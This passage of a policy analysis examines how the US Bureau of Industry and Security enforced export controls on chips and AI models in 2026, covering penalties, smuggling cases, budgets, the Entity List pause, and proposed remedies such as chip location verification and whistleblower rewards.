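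Bosch received more lenient treatment in June 2026 because it reported its own violations. Two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and automotive software without the US licences required under the foreign direct product rule. BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million and said Bosch's small compliance team had lacked the expertise to handle the rule. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's disclosure and cooperation.

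All three are established companies that keep records and can afford to pay. Chip smugglers are more likely to use front companies and false paperwork, so the government tries to prosecute the people involved. Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) highlighted an indictment of three people accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia. These cases are the most closely related to AI because the servers contain advanced chips.

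Even a successful prosecution may come too late to affect a model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the report is right, prosecutors could charge the smugglers, but DeepSeek would still have the model and could publish its weights.

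There is no public sign that BIS has ever penalised anyone over a model, its weights or hosted access. Kessler and Peters mentioned no such case when they described their achievements to Congress. BIS has had little opportunity to bring one, since it never enforced its control on weights and Anthropic shut down its models when the June 2026 letter arrived. The Cadence case is the nearest precedent because the company exported software as well as hardware, but the case depended on who the customer was.

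### Staff and money

Kessler told the House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for a large increase in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

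The request included 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Fewer people are available to inspect foreign sites than the table suggests. By the proposed amendment's count, only 11 export control officers worked in foreign regions in 2025, some of them covering several countries. Kessler's figure of 25 may include new hires or other kinds of staff. If 11 officers had done all 1,400 checks in 2024, each would have done about 127, or one every two working days.

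Congress had not granted the increase by early December 2026. The House bill would give BIS $450 million, the full amount requested and nearly double the $235 million it received for 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. A temporary measure that Trump signed in early September instead keeps most agencies at their 2026 funding until December 11, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. An Appropriations Committee summary of that measure, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, lists exceptions for the census and the FBI's Olympic preparations, but none for BIS.

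Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Figures from Peters support his argument. Enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But most of the money comes from a few large companies, and extra agents may spend their time on smugglers who have nothing to seize.

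Kessler also said that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase looks larger because the 2024 total was low. In 2023, under the previous administration, BIS imposed its largest stand-alone penalty, fining the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei.

### The pause in Entity List additions

BIS added 143 organisations to the Entity List between March and October 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's count. It had added no more by mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in the eight months to late June.

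The most likely explanation is the trade truce Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan in October 2025. Commerce then paused export-control actions affecting China and suspended the rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set that suspension to end on November 9, 2026, but later extended it. China had considerable bargaining power because American manufacturers need its rare earth minerals. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical security tool (Malay Mail, 2026).

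Miller & Chevalier also mentions staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which slowed BIS's work generally. But these problems do not explain why BIS held back listings that were ready. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had already approved the additions, which included the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT.

A list soon becomes less useful if it is not updated, because companies can avoid it by changing their names. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself. Without these updates, a seller could have claimed not to recognise the customer.

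On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List (Pereira, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, 2026). BIS will presume that any application for a licence to supply them should be denied. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, and did not say that any diversion had happened. BIS can therefore restrict exports to a company before prosecutors have enough evidence to charge it.

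One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to challenge the decision. None of the seven is in China itself, so the listings do not show that BIS has returned to its earlier approach there.

### More enforcement or more rules

Kessler thinks the bureau should concentrate on enforcing the rules it already has. The Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2026) noted that most coverage of his July testimony was about the lack of new rules and listings, while he treated enforcement as the main measure of success. When Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more security.

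Other members of both parties were dissatisfied. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on South and Central Asia, asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter from four committee chairmen, S&P Global reported. The letter identified high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment and undersea cables, where the chairmen wanted BIS to use its powers over technology supply chains. Cantwell complained that Commerce had refused to close the loophole for chips in overseas data centres, although BIS had announced its rule on the subject the day before her office published her letter. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was closer to Kessler's position. She said export controls are "only as effective as our ability to enforce them" (Office of Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

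Kessler is right that a rule achieves little without enforcement, and companies do spend money complying with rules that smugglers ignore. But more agents can't stop conduct that the rules allow, and before November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips in Malaysia legally. Enforcement also depends heavily on the Entity List, which BIS had stopped updating. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 came from Entity List violations.

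### Why these methods work badly for models

Somebody could copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model abroad in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or carry them through an airport on a drive the size of a matchbox. Exporters do not have to file a customs declaration for an electronic transfer, so BIS analysts have no shipping record to search. The developer still has its own copy afterwards and may not notice the transfer, whereas a company would eventually notice that a thousand servers were missing.

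With hosted access, almost all the evidence is in the provider's logs. BIS can demand them from an American provider, but it needs some reason to suspect that provider, which may already have deleted the conversations to protect its customers' privacy. The provider may also be the violator. Bosch had good reason to report itself because the rule clearly covered its sales, but a model developer that doubts whether an answer to a foreign user is an export has much less reason to.

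Officials who visit a foreign data centre can count its chips and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records. To find out who rented a chip or what model it trained, they need the operator's records, which local privacy law may prevent the operator from handing over.

The penalties also fit models poorly. If a provider sells a $20 monthly subscription to a foreign user who needed a licence, twice the transaction value is only $40, so the fixed maximum of about $374,000 applies. That is a small sum for a leading developer. But if the provider wrongly admits 60,000 users and BIS counts each as a separate violation, the maximum exceeds $22 billion. BIS would have to choose a figure in between, with no earlier case to guide it. It would have a similar problem if a developer gave weights to a foreign partner for free, since there would be no sale price.

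### Proposed remedies

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method is to send the chip a coded message from a computer in a known place and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which proves that the right chip answered. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

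maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key. The method cannot distinguish Singapore from nearby parts of Malaysia, but that matters less than ruling out China.

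For location checks to work, chipmakers would have to protect the key, and somebody would have to run trusted computers near the main data centres. Foreign buyers may suspect that the feature could be used to spy on them or switch off their chips. The checks would help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors. They would not help with renting, because a chip in Malaysia that a Shanghai company rents is still where it is supposed to be.

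Reports from cloud providers would address that problem more directly. The customer checks proposed in 2024 covered a very large number of accounts, but BIS could ask for reports only on tenants that rent enough computing to train a large model. Honest providers could produce these fairly cheaply from their billing records. Customers would object to giving the government details of their research, and foreign operators might refuse unless reporting was a condition of getting chips. BIS would also need staff to read the reports. If providers faced penalties for missing a suspicious tenant but none for reporting an innocent one, they would probably report far too many tenants.

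For weights, security standards look more promising than penalties after a theft. An assessor can test whether an outsider could copy the file before anyone tries, and good access logs would give investigators some of the evidence that shipping records provide for goods. BIS would now struggle to use licences to revive the standards in its January 2025 rule, because weights no longer have an ECCN and a developer that keeps its model in the United States does not need a licence. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require the standards. Strict isolation also slows down researchers who use the weights every day, and its cost would be harder for a small developer to bear than for Google.

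Rewards for whistleblowers could help BIS detect the violations that are hardest to see from outside. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. For a fine as large as the $95 million BIS imposed on Cadence, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. An engineer who saw a colleague send model weights abroad, or a data-centre employee who knew that a Singaporean tenant was a front, would have a strong reason to come forward.

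The government would pay the rewards out of money it had collected, so the main burden would be investigating tips, many of them mistaken or malicious. Some employees might go straight to BIS instead of telling their employer, giving companies less chance to find and disclose their own mistakes, as Bosch did. A reward based on fines also offers little to someone who reports a smuggler with no money or a foreign laboratory that will never pay.
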